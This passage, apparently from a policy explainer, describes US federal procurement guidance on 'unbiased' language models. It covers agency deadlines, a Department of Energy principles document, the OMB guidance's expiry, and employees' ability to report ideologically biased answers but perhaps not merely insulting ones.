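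Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and in May the Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) instructed its staff to include the two principles in new contracts for language models. The OMB guidance expires in December 2027 unless it is extended. Until then, agencies must let employees who use these models report answers that violate the principles. A federal employee can therefore complain under the order about an answer that seems ideologically biased, but may have no grounds to complain about one that seems merely insulting.
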